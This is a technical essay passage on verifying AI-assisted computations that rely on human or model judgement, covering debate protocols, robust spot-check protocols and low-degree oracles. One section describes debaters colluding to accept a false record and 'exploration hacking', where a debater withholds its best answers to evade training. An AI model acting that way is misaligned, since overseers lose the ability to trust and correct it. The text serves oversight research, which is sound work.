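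Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Prover A takes the product of two large secret primes and claims that this number is prime. A divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Both provers can use a fast test to find that the number is not prime, so B knows that the argument has a flaw. To locate the flaw, B would have to factor the number, and the security of RSA encryption rests on the difficulty of such factoring. Barnes's experiments also produced obfuscated arguments that no one had designed.

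An early idea was to let B multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of A where the factors are. This exposes a prover that only pretends it can factor. It doesn't work in general, because for some problems, such as inverting a hash function at a given value, B can't make a test case whose solution it knows.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, B doesn't have to find the flaw. It only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is:

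1. A states its answer to the original question, and B gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. A splits the claim into q subclaims, and B gives a joint probability distribution over their answers.
3. B's new numbers imply a probability for the claim that A has just split. A says whether B's earlier figure for that claim was too high, too low or about right. If A names a direction, it gains or loses in proportion to the gap between the two figures.
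4. A picks a subclaim, and the procedure repeats. At the lowest level, a human judgement takes the place of B's new numbers.

Suppose one of ten intervals contains a factor and nobody can tell which. Prover B gives each interval a 10% chance of containing it. Prover A then picks an interval, which most likely has no factor, in which case B's estimate is off by 0.1. If A repeats this at the next level, the error is about 0.01. A can't point to a large error in B's estimates, so it gains almost nothing from the obfuscation.

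Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy of A there is an estimator B whose estimates A cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth (a property called outcome indistinguishability). B needs more computation than A, by a factor that grows exponentially with q, so q has to stay small. B can also defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its subclaims a little, so an honest A needs an argument that withstands such doubts to win.

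The condition is ρ-stability. Suppose the correct answers to the subclaims are altered at random, in any correlated way, so that each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, for every ε. For example, suppose a claim holds if most studies of a drug support it, and two thirds of them do. Reversing the majority requires overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supporting study is overturned with probability 1/4 and the conclusion changes every time, so ρ = 4. An early version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.

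The method again works badly for the contract. If the conclusion requires all q subclaims to be true, overturning one at random reverses it, although each subclaim changes with probability only 1/q, so ρ = q. Splitting the contract into halves gives ρ = 2 at each of 11 levels. The theorem then guarantees an honest A a payoff of only 1/2¹², or 1/4,096, and B's estimates must have a smaller error than that. The bound on B's computation grows with the inverse square of this error, which alone contributes a factor of more than 16 million, so checking all 2,000 passages would take less computation.

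UK AISI concedes in *Computational Complexity Theory*, its list of open problems in this area, that most real computations contain at least one unstable point. For instance, a debater may have to interpret the question before presenting any evidence, and a wrong interpretation ruins everything that follows. The theorems assume that everyone already knows the answer at such points, which UK AISI considers unrealistic for debates in natural language.

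### An opponent who only samples

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with a simpler method. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them, using fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory equivalent to ρ-stability. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob uses the same calculation to set the probability of sampling each subclaim, and the debate continues on the one he draws. After d levels, a human judges the remaining claim.

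If Alice's original claim is false, each draw picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, so one debate exposes her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For example, checking three levels of majority votes over 99 subclaims each, with two thirds of them true at every level, would take 970,299 human judgements. Here ρ = 4, so each debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64, and about 190 debates with one judgement each catch it with 95% probability. Bob never has to know which subclaim is false. Honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average and with a Bob tailored to the specific Alice. For the contract, however, ρ is 2,000 if Alice lists all the passages at once, and Bob's sampling is no better than a random spot check.

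Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every level has sensitivity at least ρ and no two of the final questions are the same, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ queries to the oracle. This is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks very few questions but Bob must already know the answers to all of them. The proof extends the flipped-answer attack from one answer to a set of answers, chosen so that flipping them reverses the conclusion but the checker rarely looks at any of them.

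This limit arises because the theory assumes nothing about the oracle. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires treating the oracle as something other than a black box. They think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but they leave room for other assumptions. One would be a promise that the judge belongs to a known learnable class. The lower bound depends on flipping a set of the judge's answers while leaving the rest unchanged, but many learnable classes contain no function that differs from the judge in just that way.

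### Objections from the single-prover side

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of which tells the truth, and incentives that make them oppose each other.

The objection about ability has a good theoretical answer when a human could judge every step. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest prover that can carry out the T log T steps beats a liar with unlimited computing power. Li and colleagues require even less of Bob, who only has to understand the structure of the argument. The objection still applies to prover-estimator debate, where B has to use more computation than A.

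Truthfulness is harder. The theorems show that honesty is a winning strategy without assuming that the provers have an honest character, and the hope is that systems trained to win will find that strategy. Chen and colleagues point out that Irving, Christiano and Amodei made this depend on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Doubly-efficient debate proves that condition for computations that humans can judge step by step, but obfuscated arguments show that it can fail for others. Even if a winning strategy exists, training may not find it, as the examples of Lechner and colleagues show.

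Incentives are the weakest point. If B cooperates with A instead of competing, B can accept a false record, and the verifier gains no information from its acceptance. Zero-sum rewards discourage this during training, but they only work on behaviour that the systems try. UK AISI lists as an unsolved problem for debate "exploration hacking", in which a debater withholds its best answers so that training never reinforces them. After training, there are no rewards or human raters, and an outside observer cannot tell whether B has found no errors or has stopped looking for them.

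## The case for computations that tolerate wrong answers

A verifier can do without a second prover if a few false answers cannot change the result, as a single one could in the parity example. Suppose a company asks an AI system whether most of its 10,000 customer complaints concern late delivery. A human reader acts as the oracle by judging each complaint, and the computation counts the answers. If the true count is 4,800, a prover that claims a majority has to misreport at least 201 answers. A reader who rechecks 200 complaints at random has a 98% chance of finding at least one of the false answers.

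Chen and colleagues build their first positive result on this difference. The result sets a condition only on the computation and assumes nothing about the oracle, so it applies equally whether the oracle is a lawyer, a trained model or a function that nobody could learn.

### What robustness requires

If an ε-robust computation uses 10,000 oracle answers and ε = 0.01, its output stays the same when any 100 of them change. The smallest useful ε is 1/10,000, because anything lower permits no changes, so changing a single answer never changes a robust computation's output.

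Chen and colleagues require this for every possible input. The complaint count doesn't meet that requirement, because if the true count is 4,990, 11 false answers create a majority. In their follow-up paper, Goldwasser and Kalai define robustness for one input at a time and in one direction only. They require that a false claim depend on at least a fraction ε of the answers being false. By this definition, the count is 1%-robust unless the true number is between 4,902 and 5,000. The verifier doesn't need to know whether an input meets the condition, but it also gets no warning when one doesn't. When the true count is 4,990, a check of 200 random answers misses all 11 false ones about 80% of the time.

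Adaptive queries complicate the counting. If a complaint's category determines a follow-up question, one false category puts two entries in the list out of line with the true list, although the prover lied only once. Chen and colleagues therefore count lies instead of differences. They divide the questions into levels, where level 1 depends only on the input, level 2 also depends on the answers at level 1, and so on. A list counts as ε-close to the true one if this procedure can produce it:

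1. Write down the true questions and answers at level 1, and change some of them.
2. Work out which level 2 questions follow from the altered list, fill in the oracle's correct answers, and change some of these entries.
3. Continue in this way to the last level, with changes to at most a fraction ε of all entries in total.

The computation is ε-robust if every such list leads to the same output as the true one.

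This is a demanding condition, because an early lie counts as one change however many later questions it redirects. Suppose the first of 10,000 questions is which country's law governs a contract, and all the others depend on the answer. One false answer can then replace the whole inquiry with a different one. If that changes the verdict, no amount of care over the other 9,999 questions makes the computation robust. (Stability in prover-estimator debate has the same weakness.)

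### Commit, prove, then spot-check

The simplest of Chen and colleagues' protocols is an argument, so it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. For a computation with 10,000 queries and ε = 0.01, it works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation, lists all 10,000 questions and answers, and sends the verifier a hash-tree commitment to the list.
2. The prover shows that it knows a list that matches the commitment, and that the computation asks exactly these questions and outputs 1 when it receives these answers.
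3. The verifier picks 2/ε = 200 positions at random. The prover opens them, and the verifier puts each of the 200 questions to the oracle.
4. The verifier accepts if the proof and the openings are valid and the oracle confirms all 200 answers.

For step 2, Chen and colleagues use a protocol that Kilian published in 1992. The prover writes a probabilistically checkable proof, commits to it with another hash tree and opens the few places that the verifier wants to read. Such proofs fail for computations that query an arbitrary oracle, but in step 2 the prover treats the oracle's answers as given data and does not claim that they are true. The prover is therefore proving an ordinary mathematical claim, and the oracle is involved only in step 3.

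The prover has to *know* a list with the desired output, because so many lists share the same commitment that one almost certainly exists whether or not the prover knows it. Kilian's protocol guarantees this knowledge. If a prover succeeds in step 2, an efficient procedure can extract a list from it by rerunning it from just after the commitment. This list is fixed before the verifier chooses its 200 positions, and the commitment stops the prover from opening any of them differently.

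Suppose the claim is false. The extracted list still leads to the output 1, so by robustness more than 100 of its answers must be wrong. Each random check misses them with probability below 0.99, and all 200 checks miss them with probability below 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. (The published theorem states a looser bound of 1/2.) With 459 checks, the probability falls below 1%. These numbers depend on ε but not on the length of the computation, so a million queries with the same ε would also take 200 checks. A few false answers will often go undetected, but so few can't change the output.

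The protocol tolerates fewer honest mistakes than the computation does. Chen and colleagues assume an honest prover that can query the oracle itself. Suppose an AI system has to predict the answers instead, as in debate, and is wrong about one complaint in 200. Robustness guarantees that the output is still right, but the system passes all 200 checks only 37% of the time. The verifier could allow for this by making more checks and accepting a few mismatches. With 2,000 checks and up to 10 mismatches allowed, a prover that gets 0.2% of the answers wrong passes more than 99% of the time, while a list with more than 1% of its answers wrong passes at most about 1% of the time.

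### Why the prover must not know what the verifier will check

In the protocol above, the verifier reveals its 200 positions only after the prover has committed. Goldwasser and Kalai remove this exchange so that the prover can send a single message. A setup procedure picks the positions in advance and hides them in the public parameters. The verifier holds a secret key that recovers the entries at those positions from the proof. To make the chance of error negligible, the verifier checks about λ/ε entries, where λ is a security parameter. With λ = 128, a common setting, and ε = 0.01, it makes 12,800 checks. That is more than the 10,000 queries in the complaint count, so the scheme saves queries only for much longer computations.

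Goldwasser and Kalai also prove that the verifier's secret key is hard to avoid. If the verifier has no secret key and makes no random choices, the prover can work out which answers the verifier will look at and falsify only the others. Their theorem builds on this idea and holds even for a simple majority vote. For robust computations in general, a deterministic public verifier needs many oracle queries when the public parameters are shorter than the input and the setup doesn't consult the oracle. So a company that has checked a proof with its secret key can't simply pass the proof to an outside auditor.

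Goldwasser and Kalai also cover proofs that the prover updates after every step, which would suit an AI system that works with a user over days. Each intermediate state that the prover certifies must then be robust. A robust final answer doesn't guarantee this, because a count that ends at 4,000 out of 10,000 may have been 50 out of 100 early on.

### Versions that are sound against any prover

Hash trees don't bind a prover with unlimited computing power, so for this case Chen and colleagues rely on interactive proofs of proximity, which handle inputs too long for the verifier to read in full. *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* (2020) explains that in the non-interactive kind, the verifier reads only a small part of the input, so it only has to reject inputs that are far from every valid one. For a list of 10,000 answers and ε = 0.01, "far" means that at least about 100 entries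 would have to change to make the list valid.

Chen and colleagues apply such a proof to the true list of questions and answers. The input and the oracle determine every entry, so nobody needs to write the list down in advance. If the claim is false, then by robustness no list close to the true one leads to the output 1. The true list is therefore far from every valid list, so the verifier will probably reject it.

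The verifier still needs to read entries of the true list. It waits until the end of the exchange to name the positions it wants, and the prover supplies the question and answer at each one. The verifier checks the answers with the oracle. When no question depends on an earlier answer, an ordinary computation determines the questions from the input, so a standard interactive proof can confirm that the prover has stated them correctly.

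With adaptive queries, this last check no longer works, because the questions at level 2 depend on the oracle's answers at level 1. Adding a second proof of proximity for the level 2 questions isn't enough, because it only shows that they follow from *some* list close to the true level 1 list. Robustness protects only the final output, so two nearby lists at level 1 can lead to very different questions at level 2. The prover can wait to see which level 2 positions the verifier requests, and then choose a nearby list that gives it convenient questions at those positions.

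The repair is for the prover to send a checksum for each level at the start. A checksum is a string computed from a list so that two different lists never have the same checksum if both are close to the same third list. For example, suppose seven yes-or-no answers are numbered 1 to 7 in binary, and the checksum is the XOR of the numbers of all the yes answers, which adds each binary digit without carrying. If answers 1, 2 and 6 are yes, the checksum of 001, 010 and 110 is 101. Changing one or two answers always changes the checksum, because no position has the number 000 and no two positions have the same number. The eight lists that differ from the true one in at most one place differ from each other in at most two, so they all have different checksums, and three bits bind the prover to one of them.

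Each proof of proximity now also has to show that the lists match their checksums. This leaves only one possible list at level 1, which fixes the questions at level 2, and so on up the levels. Lists further away may share a checksum, but the proofs of proximity already exclude them. Extra computing power doesn't help the prover, because no other nearby list has the same checksum. The drawback is that the checksums are long. Chen and colleagues use Reed–Solomon codes, which need two field elements for each change they guard against, so allowing for 100 changes takes 200 elements, while a hash-tree commitment is one short string for a list of any length.

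The table compares the three protocols for a computation with ℓ oracle queries in d levels, an input of length n and a circuit of depth D (the length of its longest chain of gates). It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors, the length of each question and the security settings.

| | Sound against any prover, no adaptive queries | Sound against any prover, adaptive queries | Sound against provers with limited computing power, adaptive queries |
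|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the oracle | 1/ε | d/ε | 1/ε |
| Rounds of messages | D | dD | constant |
| Verifier's running time | εℓD + 1/ε + n | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | 1/ε + n |

The term εℓD is the main source of extra work when the protocol does without cryptography. At ε = 0.01 and a depth of 100 it equals ℓ, so the verifier's machine does work proportional to the whole list even though the human reader answers few questions. The verifier can reduce this term by running the protocol with a smaller ε, since a 1%-robust computation is also 0.1%-robust, but it then has to ask the reader more questions. Adding levels also requires more questions. Because the protocol divides ε among the levels, ten levels take about 29 times as many questions as one, and slightly more once the error of each proof is reduced to compensate. The cryptographic argument is at least as efficient on every measure,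 and it is the natural choice when the prover is an AI system with limited computing power.

### The contract is not robust

Chen and colleagues introduce their work with the contract example, but their first result does not cover it. A single answer can reverse the verdict, so ε must be below 1/2,000. A spot check of 2/ε answers would then take more than 4,000 questions, twice as many as reading the whole contract. Ignoring a single bad passage would also be unreasonable, because even a misplaced comma can cost millions.

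A different verdict, such as "at most 5% of the passages are bad", could tolerate some wrong answers if the true share is well away from 5%. This may be good enough for telling better drafts from worse ones during training, but not for deciding whether to sign.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement because people make mistakes, so an output that depends on a few of their answers isn't very meaningful. The argument has some merit, since a lawyer who wrongly objects to one good passage in 1,000 would approve a flawless contract with 2,000 passages only 13% of the time. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing the question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. They expect this to make many natural tasks robust, but they have not formalised the idea and list it as an open problem. They also leave open which realistic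 tasks satisfy the assumption.

Majority votes do not help with the contract. Suppose 101 lawyers read every passage, giving 202,000 answers, and all of them reject the one bad passage. A prover then has to change 51 votes to get the contract approved, which is only about one answer in 4,000. A spot check would therefore need about 8,000 answers, four times as many as one lawyer would give by reading the whole contract once.

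No scheme that asks about one passage at a time can make ε larger than 1/2,000. However the computation distributes its questions over a flawless contract, at least one passage receives no more than 1/2,000 of them. Suppose that this passage is bad instead, and that the prover extends the flipped-answer attack to every question about it, answering as if the passage were good. The computation then runs as it would for the flawless contract and approves the bad one.

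This argument would not apply to questions that cover many passages. If the lawyer answered "Is any of these 1,000 passages bad?" for many random halves of the contract, one bad passage would affect about half the answers. But the lawyer would have to read 1,000 passages to answer each question, which is the work the protocol is meant to save.

Majority votes helped with the contract in doubly-efficient debate, but they only had to handle small shifts in the probability of each answer. A robust computation has to withstand a prover that concentrates all its false answers on one passage.

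### Independent errors and repeated mistakes

Redundancy works well against errors that nobody has chosen. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) studies computations that can repeat queries, where each answer is independently correct with at least some fixed probability above 1/2. Suppose the lawyer misjudges a passage 10% of the time, independently at each reading. The majority of 19 readings is then wrong only about four times in a million, and the chance of even one wrong majority across all 2,000 passages is below 1%.

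Repeating each of N queries about log(N/Q) times generally keeps the total chance of error below Q. Feige and colleagues prove that an AND over N answers needs fewer queries, on the order of N log(1/Q) in total, so the number of readings per passage does not have to grow with the length of the contract. This is because a few favourable readings are enough to clear a passage, and only a passage that keeps drawing objections needs many more. Parity, however, does need on the order of N log(N/Q) queries. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023) later determined how the number of queries for OR, the mirror image of AND, depends on the error rate and the desired reliability. According to *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025), most research still concerns specific functions, often the ones from the 1994 paper.

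So an AND can tolerate random errors with little overhead and still fail when a prover chooses the errors. Feige and colleagues similarly distinguish their model of random errors from earlier ones in which an adversary corrupts up to k answers, and they note that the random model can tolerate relatively many more errors. ε-robustness concerns adversarial errors, so a formal theory of redundancy for Chen and colleagues' protocol would have to address this harder case, which results on random noise don't cover.

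Even when nobody chooses the errors, repetition only works if the errors are independent. A trained model with fixed weights and no randomness in its output gives the same answer every time it receives the same question, so if it misjudges a passage once, all 19 votes are wrong. Adding randomness to the output doesn't necessarily help. If the model gives the wrong answer about a passage 70% of the time, the majority of 19 answers is wrong 97% of the time.

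An average error rate doesn't show whether a model's errors are random or systematic. A model that errs one time in ten on every passage has an error rate of 10%, and so does a model that always errs on the same 200 passages out of 2,000. A test with one answer per question can't distinguish them. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers makes the first model nearly perfect but doesn't improve the second. Rephrasing the question or asking other people helps only to the extent that different phrasings or people produce different mistakes, which has to be measured.

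Debate protocols have a similar gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask but do not answer whether their protocols could handle an oracle that is wrong on a subset of queries, either an arbitrary one of limited size or a random one.

A robust computation can tolerate repeated mistakes if there are few enough of them, but they reduce the margin that protects it from the prover. Suppose a model replaces the human reader in the complaint count, where the true total is 4,800, and wrongly assigns 50 other complaints to late delivery. These mistakes do not create a majority by themselves, but the prover now needs only 151 false answers to create one, instead of 201.

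## The case for oracles that are low-degree polynomials

The second positive result of Chen and colleagues requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial that the parties can query anywhere in the field. The verifier still makes only one query, even if one wrong answer reverses the output, as it does for the contract.

### One query at a random point

A small example modulo 11 shows how the protocol works. The oracle is O(z) = z² + 1, and the computation applies it twice, starting from 2. It asks for O(2), which is 5, and then for O(5), which is 26, or 4 modulo 11. The queries are adaptive, since the second question is the first answer. The prover claims that the result is 4:

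1. The prover finds a polynomial G that passes through the questions in order, so that G(1) = 2 and G(2) = 5. Here G(t) = 3t − 1. It also computes F(t) = O(G(t)) = 9t² − 6t + 2, which passes through the answers, since F(1) = 5 and F(2) = 4. It sends the verifier a commitment to each polynomial.
2. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows two polynomials that match the commitments, and that the computation gives the claimed result if its i-th question is G(i) and the answer is F(i).
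3. The verifier picks a random field element u. The prover replies with G(u) and F(u), and proves that the committed polynomials take these values at u.
4. The verifier asks the oracle about G(u) and accepts if the answer is F(u).

If u = 6, the prover sends G(6) = 6 and F(6) = 4. The oracle's answer is O(6) = 37, which is also 4 modulo 11, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover claims 7 instead. It has to commit to a false polynomial that gives 5 at t = 1 and 7 at t = 2, such as F(t) + 3(t − 1). At u = 6 this polynomial gives 8, while the oracle gives 4. Any false polynomial agrees with the true one at no more than two of the 11 values of u, because both have degree at most 2. Changing the questions doesn't help the prover either. If F(t) = O(G(t)) for every t, all the answers are correct for the questions in G, and step 2 shows that these are the questions the computation requires.

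A field of 11 elements is too small for real use. In general, a computation with S gates makes at most S queries, so G has degree at most S, and F has degree at most Sd if the oracle has degree d. A false F then passes the check for at most Sd values of u. With a million gates, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, that is 10⁸ values out of about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a false claim passes with probability at most about 3 × 10⁻³¹. Chen and colleagues add to this a negligible chance that the prover breaks the cryptography.

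The verifier's running time is also modest, growing roughly in proportion to the length of the input and of a single query. The honest prover does more work, because it may have to query the oracle at up to Sd points to construct F. For a computation that makes at most a million queries, that is up to 100 million. This may be feasible if the oracle is a program, but not if a lawyer has to answer every query.

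The flipped-answer attack fails because two different low-degree oracles over a large field differ almost everywhere, rather than at a single point. Barbara and colleagues give this as the reason their impossibility proof doesn't seem to extend to low-degree oracles.

### Yes-or-no answers need many variables

Chen and colleagues define an oracle's degree by encoding each question as a single field element and requiring a polynomial in one variable that gives the oracle's yes-or-no answer, as 1 or 0, to every question of up to n bits. A non-constant polynomial of degree d takes each value at most d times, so it can equal 0 or 1 at no more than 2d points. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of up to n bits, so d must be at least 2ⁿ. That is 1,024 for questions of up to ten bits and more than 10³⁰ for questions of up to 100 bits. But the theorem allows d to grow only polynomially with n. Read literally,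 the theorem therefore covers only oracles that give the same answer to every question, once the questions are long enough.

The theorem is nontrivial if the answers can be arbitrary field elements, as with z² + 1. For example, the oracle could be a supplier whose price is a polynomial in the quantity ordered. But a verifier can learn a one-variable polynomial of degree 100 from 101 values, so the protocol saves at most 100 queries.

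For yes-or-no oracles, the natural fix is to use one variable for each bit of the question. If each question has m bits, the extension with degree at most 1 in each variable has total degree at most m. Chen and colleagues use such an extension in their database example. The proof needs only small changes. G becomes a curve of m polynomials G₁, …, Gₘ, one for each bit, so that (G₁(i), …, Gₘ(i)) is the i-th question. The polynomial F(t) = O(G₁(t), …, Gₘ(t)) then has degree at most Sm. The prover commits to m + 1 polynomials, and the verifier still makes one query. With 100-bit questions and a million gates, the degree of F is again at most 10⁸, so the bound of 3 × 10⁻³¹ still holds.

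This version also saves far more queries, since nobody could learn an arbitrary function on 100 bits.

The many-variable protocol is older than the theorem. In 2022, Chen (a different Chen), Chiesa and Spooner presented a form of it in *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds* and traced the idea to a 2008 paper by Kalai and Raz. In their description, the prover sends F itself instead of a commitment. For n queries to an oracle with m variables and degree at most d in each, F has at most nmd coefficients, and a false F passes with probability at most nmd divided by the size of the field.

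### Algebrization, and provers with unlimited power

The verifier cannot complete the last step of the sum-check protocol with an ordinary oracle, because it needs the oracle's value at random field elements. Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization* (2008), let the verifier query that value. They say that a theorem of the form "every problem in class C is also in class D" algebrizes if it remains true when C has access to any oracle A and D has access to any low-degree extension of A. They prove that IP = PSPACE algebrizes, so one prover is enough to verify a polynomial-space computation that queries A if the verifier can query a low-degree extension of A.

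The two sides have different oracles because the computation can query A only at 0s and 1s. Aaronson and Wigderson did not know how to prove the theorem when the computation can query the extension too. Fortnow had earlier built a single oracle for both sides, which he had to do recursively. He extended a yes-or-no function to a polynomial, wrote the polynomial's values in binary, extended the resulting yes-or-no function, and so on without end.

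The protocol of Aaronson and Wigderson is sound against any prover, whereas that of Chen and colleagues is an argument, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. If the verifier only needs to save on oracle queries, cryptography is unnecessary. The prover can send all of F, and the verifier can rerun the computation using answers from F, construct the curve from the queries that come up, and query the oracle at one random point on it. The error bound then holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the verifier must do at least as much work as the computation itself.

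For shallow circuits, the verifier needs to do much less work. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed an interactive proof that uses the sum-check protocol to work through a circuit one layer at a time. The proof can also handle layers of oracle gates, with the verifier querying the oracle at one field point for each such layer.

For computations in general, nobody knows whether short protocols for low-degree oracles can be sound against provers with unlimited computing power. Chiesa and Liu ruled out efficient PCPs for these oracles by choosing a small set of low-degree polynomials that are hard to distinguish from the zero polynomial. Barbara and colleagues see no way to extend this approach to arguments, because an argument may fail on this small set and still work for a typical random polynomial.

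### How safe the commitments are

The security of the commitments in the theorem depends on the short integer solution (SIS) problem. The input is a random table A of integers modulo q, with many more columns than rows. The task is to find a list z of small integers, not all zero, such that Az = 0 modulo q. If the integers in z did not have to be small, ordinary linear algebra would solve the problem quickly.

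In the simplest SIS commitment, the prover commits to a list s of small integers by sending As. If the prover could also open this commitment to a different list s′, then A(s − s′) would be 0, and s − s′ would solve the SIS problem. Chen and colleagues use a more elaborate scheme that can open a polynomial at a single point. It relies on Module-SIS, a version of SIS in which A has a repeating structure that saves space.

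As of early December 2026, no practical attack on SIS is known at the sizes used in current standards, but attacks have been improving. The signature standard Dilithium (now officially ML-DSA) relies on a variant of SIS. *Solving SIS in any norm via Gaussian sampling* (Bollauf, Pouly and Shen, 2026) gives an algorithm that is at least 2⁵⁰ times faster than one from 2025, though still too slow to break Dilithium. For some parameters outside the range that cryptographers use, the only known efficient algorithm was quantum until *No exponential quantum speedup for SIS^∞ anymore* (Kothari, O'Donnell and Wu, 2025) gave efficient classical algorithms.

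In August 2026 a researcher announced a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems, the family to which SIS belongs, but it had critical errors, as fprox (2026) explains in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* Anthropic's Claude then found a quantum algorithm for the problems behind ML-DSA and the encryption standard ML-KEM. Jungco (2026) reports in *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* that the current standards hold. Antipov (2026) writes in *Claude нашёл квантовый алгоритм против задач, на которых держатся стандарты ML-KEM* that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would not be enough to break the smallest keys.

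The repeating structure of Module-SIS is another possible weakness. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2026), no expert would now recommend ideal lattices, which are highly structured, as a foundation for security. Module-SIS generally uses less structure, so the criticism does not apply to it directly.

The theorem assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves SIS. A polynomial-time quantum algorithm would make that assumption false for provers with quantum computers, even if the attack took more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations and so posed no practical threat to the protocol. AI provers raise an additional concern, because AI systems are now finding attacks of this kind themselves.

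The protocol doesn't need lattices, because the prover can commit to G and F by hashing their coefficients. After it receives u, it can use Kilian's protocol to prove that the hashed polynomials fit the computation and take the stated values at u. This requires only the kind of hash function that hash trees use, which Kilian's protocol needs anyway. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner also need only this kind of hash function for their short arguments about random low-degree oracles.

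### Who answers at field points

The verifier's single query is a list of field elements, usually not all 0s and 1s. Someone has to supply the polynomial's value at that point, and that value can contain a lot of information. Aaronson and Wigderson give an example due to Juma, Kabanets, Rackoff and Shpilka. If the extension of a function on m bits has degree at most 1 in each variable, the sum of the function's 2ᵐ values equals 2ᵐ times the extension's value at (1/2, …, 1/2). Here 1/2 is the field element that gives 1 when doubled, which exists in every field where 2 is not 0.

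The earlier extension of a lawyer's four answers was g(x, y) = 1 − y + xy. Modulo 11, 1/2 is 6, and g(6, 6) = 31, which is 9. Multiplying by 4 gives 36, or 3 modulo 11, the number of yeses. In the same way, a verifier could find the parity of 1,000 answers without a prover by making one query to their extension modulo a prime above 1,000, but whoever supplies the value has in effect counted all the yeses.

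For a database, this work is possible but takes a lot of computation, because each value of the extension generally depends on every entry, and there may be a billion of them. Nobody can compute the value in advance, since the evaluation point depends on u, which the prover must not know before it commits. So a trusted party has to read the whole database again for each proof. It would be simpler for that party to read the database once and publish a hash-tree commitment to it. The prover could then use an ordinary succinct argument to prove that it ran the computation correctly on entries that match the commitment, and the verifier would not have to query the database.

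A person can't answer queries at field points. The verifier could compute the value at such a point from ordinary answers, but it would generally need the lawyer to read all 2,000 passages of the contract.

There is an exception if the person's rule has low total degree. Suppose a lawyer scores clauses on 20 yes-or-no features, with a fixed number of points for each feature and each pair of features. The rule has 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 coefficients, including a constant, and 211 well-chosen ordinary questions determine all of them. The verifier can then compute the rule's value at any field point. But it has now learned the whole rule, so it no longer needs the lawyer to answer the computation's queries. (For a trained model with known weights, anyone can do the arithmetic at field points.)

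Cryptographers have faced a similar problem. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner wanted proofs that could cover computations that include the proofs' own verifier, so they used an oracle that is a random low-degree polynomial. Trusted hardware could provide such an oracle, but nobody has a practical way to do it in software. The obvious approach, replacing each gate of a hash function with a polynomial, makes the degree too high because it can double with every layer of gates. A circuit of depth D can reach a degree of about 2ᴰ, and widely used hash functions have depths from 25 to about 3,000.

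In *Proof-Carrying Data From Arithmetized Random Oracles*, Chen, Chiesa and colleagues (2023) avoid this growth by turning the check of a hash value, rather than the hash function itself, into a polynomial. Given an input, a claimed output and the value on every wire of the hash function's circuit, a shallow formula can check each gate separately. The resulting polynomial's degree is roughly proportional to the circuit's size. In their arithmetised random oracle model, all parties can query both a random function, which represents the hash function, and a polynomial, which represents the check. A real hash function could plausibly replace this oracle because its circuit is public, but nobody has such a circuit for a lawyer's judgement.

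### Oracles that are only close to a polynomial

An oracle may also match a polynomial P at most field points and be wrong at the remaining fraction δ, for example because a machine has learned P imperfectly. If an honest prover needs 100 million values to construct F and δ is one in a million, about 100 of those values will be wrong. A single wrong value makes simple interpolation produce the wrong polynomial, so the prover has to correct the errors first.

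The verifier has a different problem in the many-variable version, where the curve passes through only a tiny share of the possible query points. An oracle with a small overall error rate could therefore be wrong along most of the curve. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner note that in the earlier protocols the verifier adds a random point to the curve. If the verifier adds this point after the questions are fixed, its query is almost exactly uniformly random, and the oracle's answer is wrong with probability about δ.

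The verifier can also correct the oracle's errors itself. To find P(z), where P has total degree d, it picks a random direction v and queries the oracle at z + v, z + 2v, …, z + (d + 1)v, in a field where these multiples of v are all different. Along this line, P is a polynomial of degree at most d in one variable, so d + 1 correct values determine it, and hence P(z). Each query point is individually uniformly random, so the oracle is wrong there with probability at most δ. All d + 1 answers are therefore correct with probability at least 1 − (d + 1)δ.

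For example, take P(x, y) = 1 − y + xy modulo 11, which has total degree 2, and suppose the verifier wants P(3, 5). With the direction (2, 1), it queries (5, 6), (7, 7) and (9, 8) and receives 3, 10 and 10. These are the values of q(t) = P(3 + 2t, 5 + t) at t = 1, 2 and 3. Since q has degree at most 2, q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). This gives 9 − 30 + 10 = −11, which is 0 modulo 11 and equals P(3, 5).

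Higher degrees require more accurate oracles. If d = 100 and the oracle is wrong at one point in 1,000, a correction takes 101 queries and succeeds with probability at least 89.9%. Taking the majority result from five random directions uses 505 queries and is right more than 99% of the time. But if the oracle is wrong at 1% of points, 1 − (d + 1)δ is negative, so the bound gives no guarantee. More sophisticated decoding methods can tolerate higher error rates by querying more points on each line.

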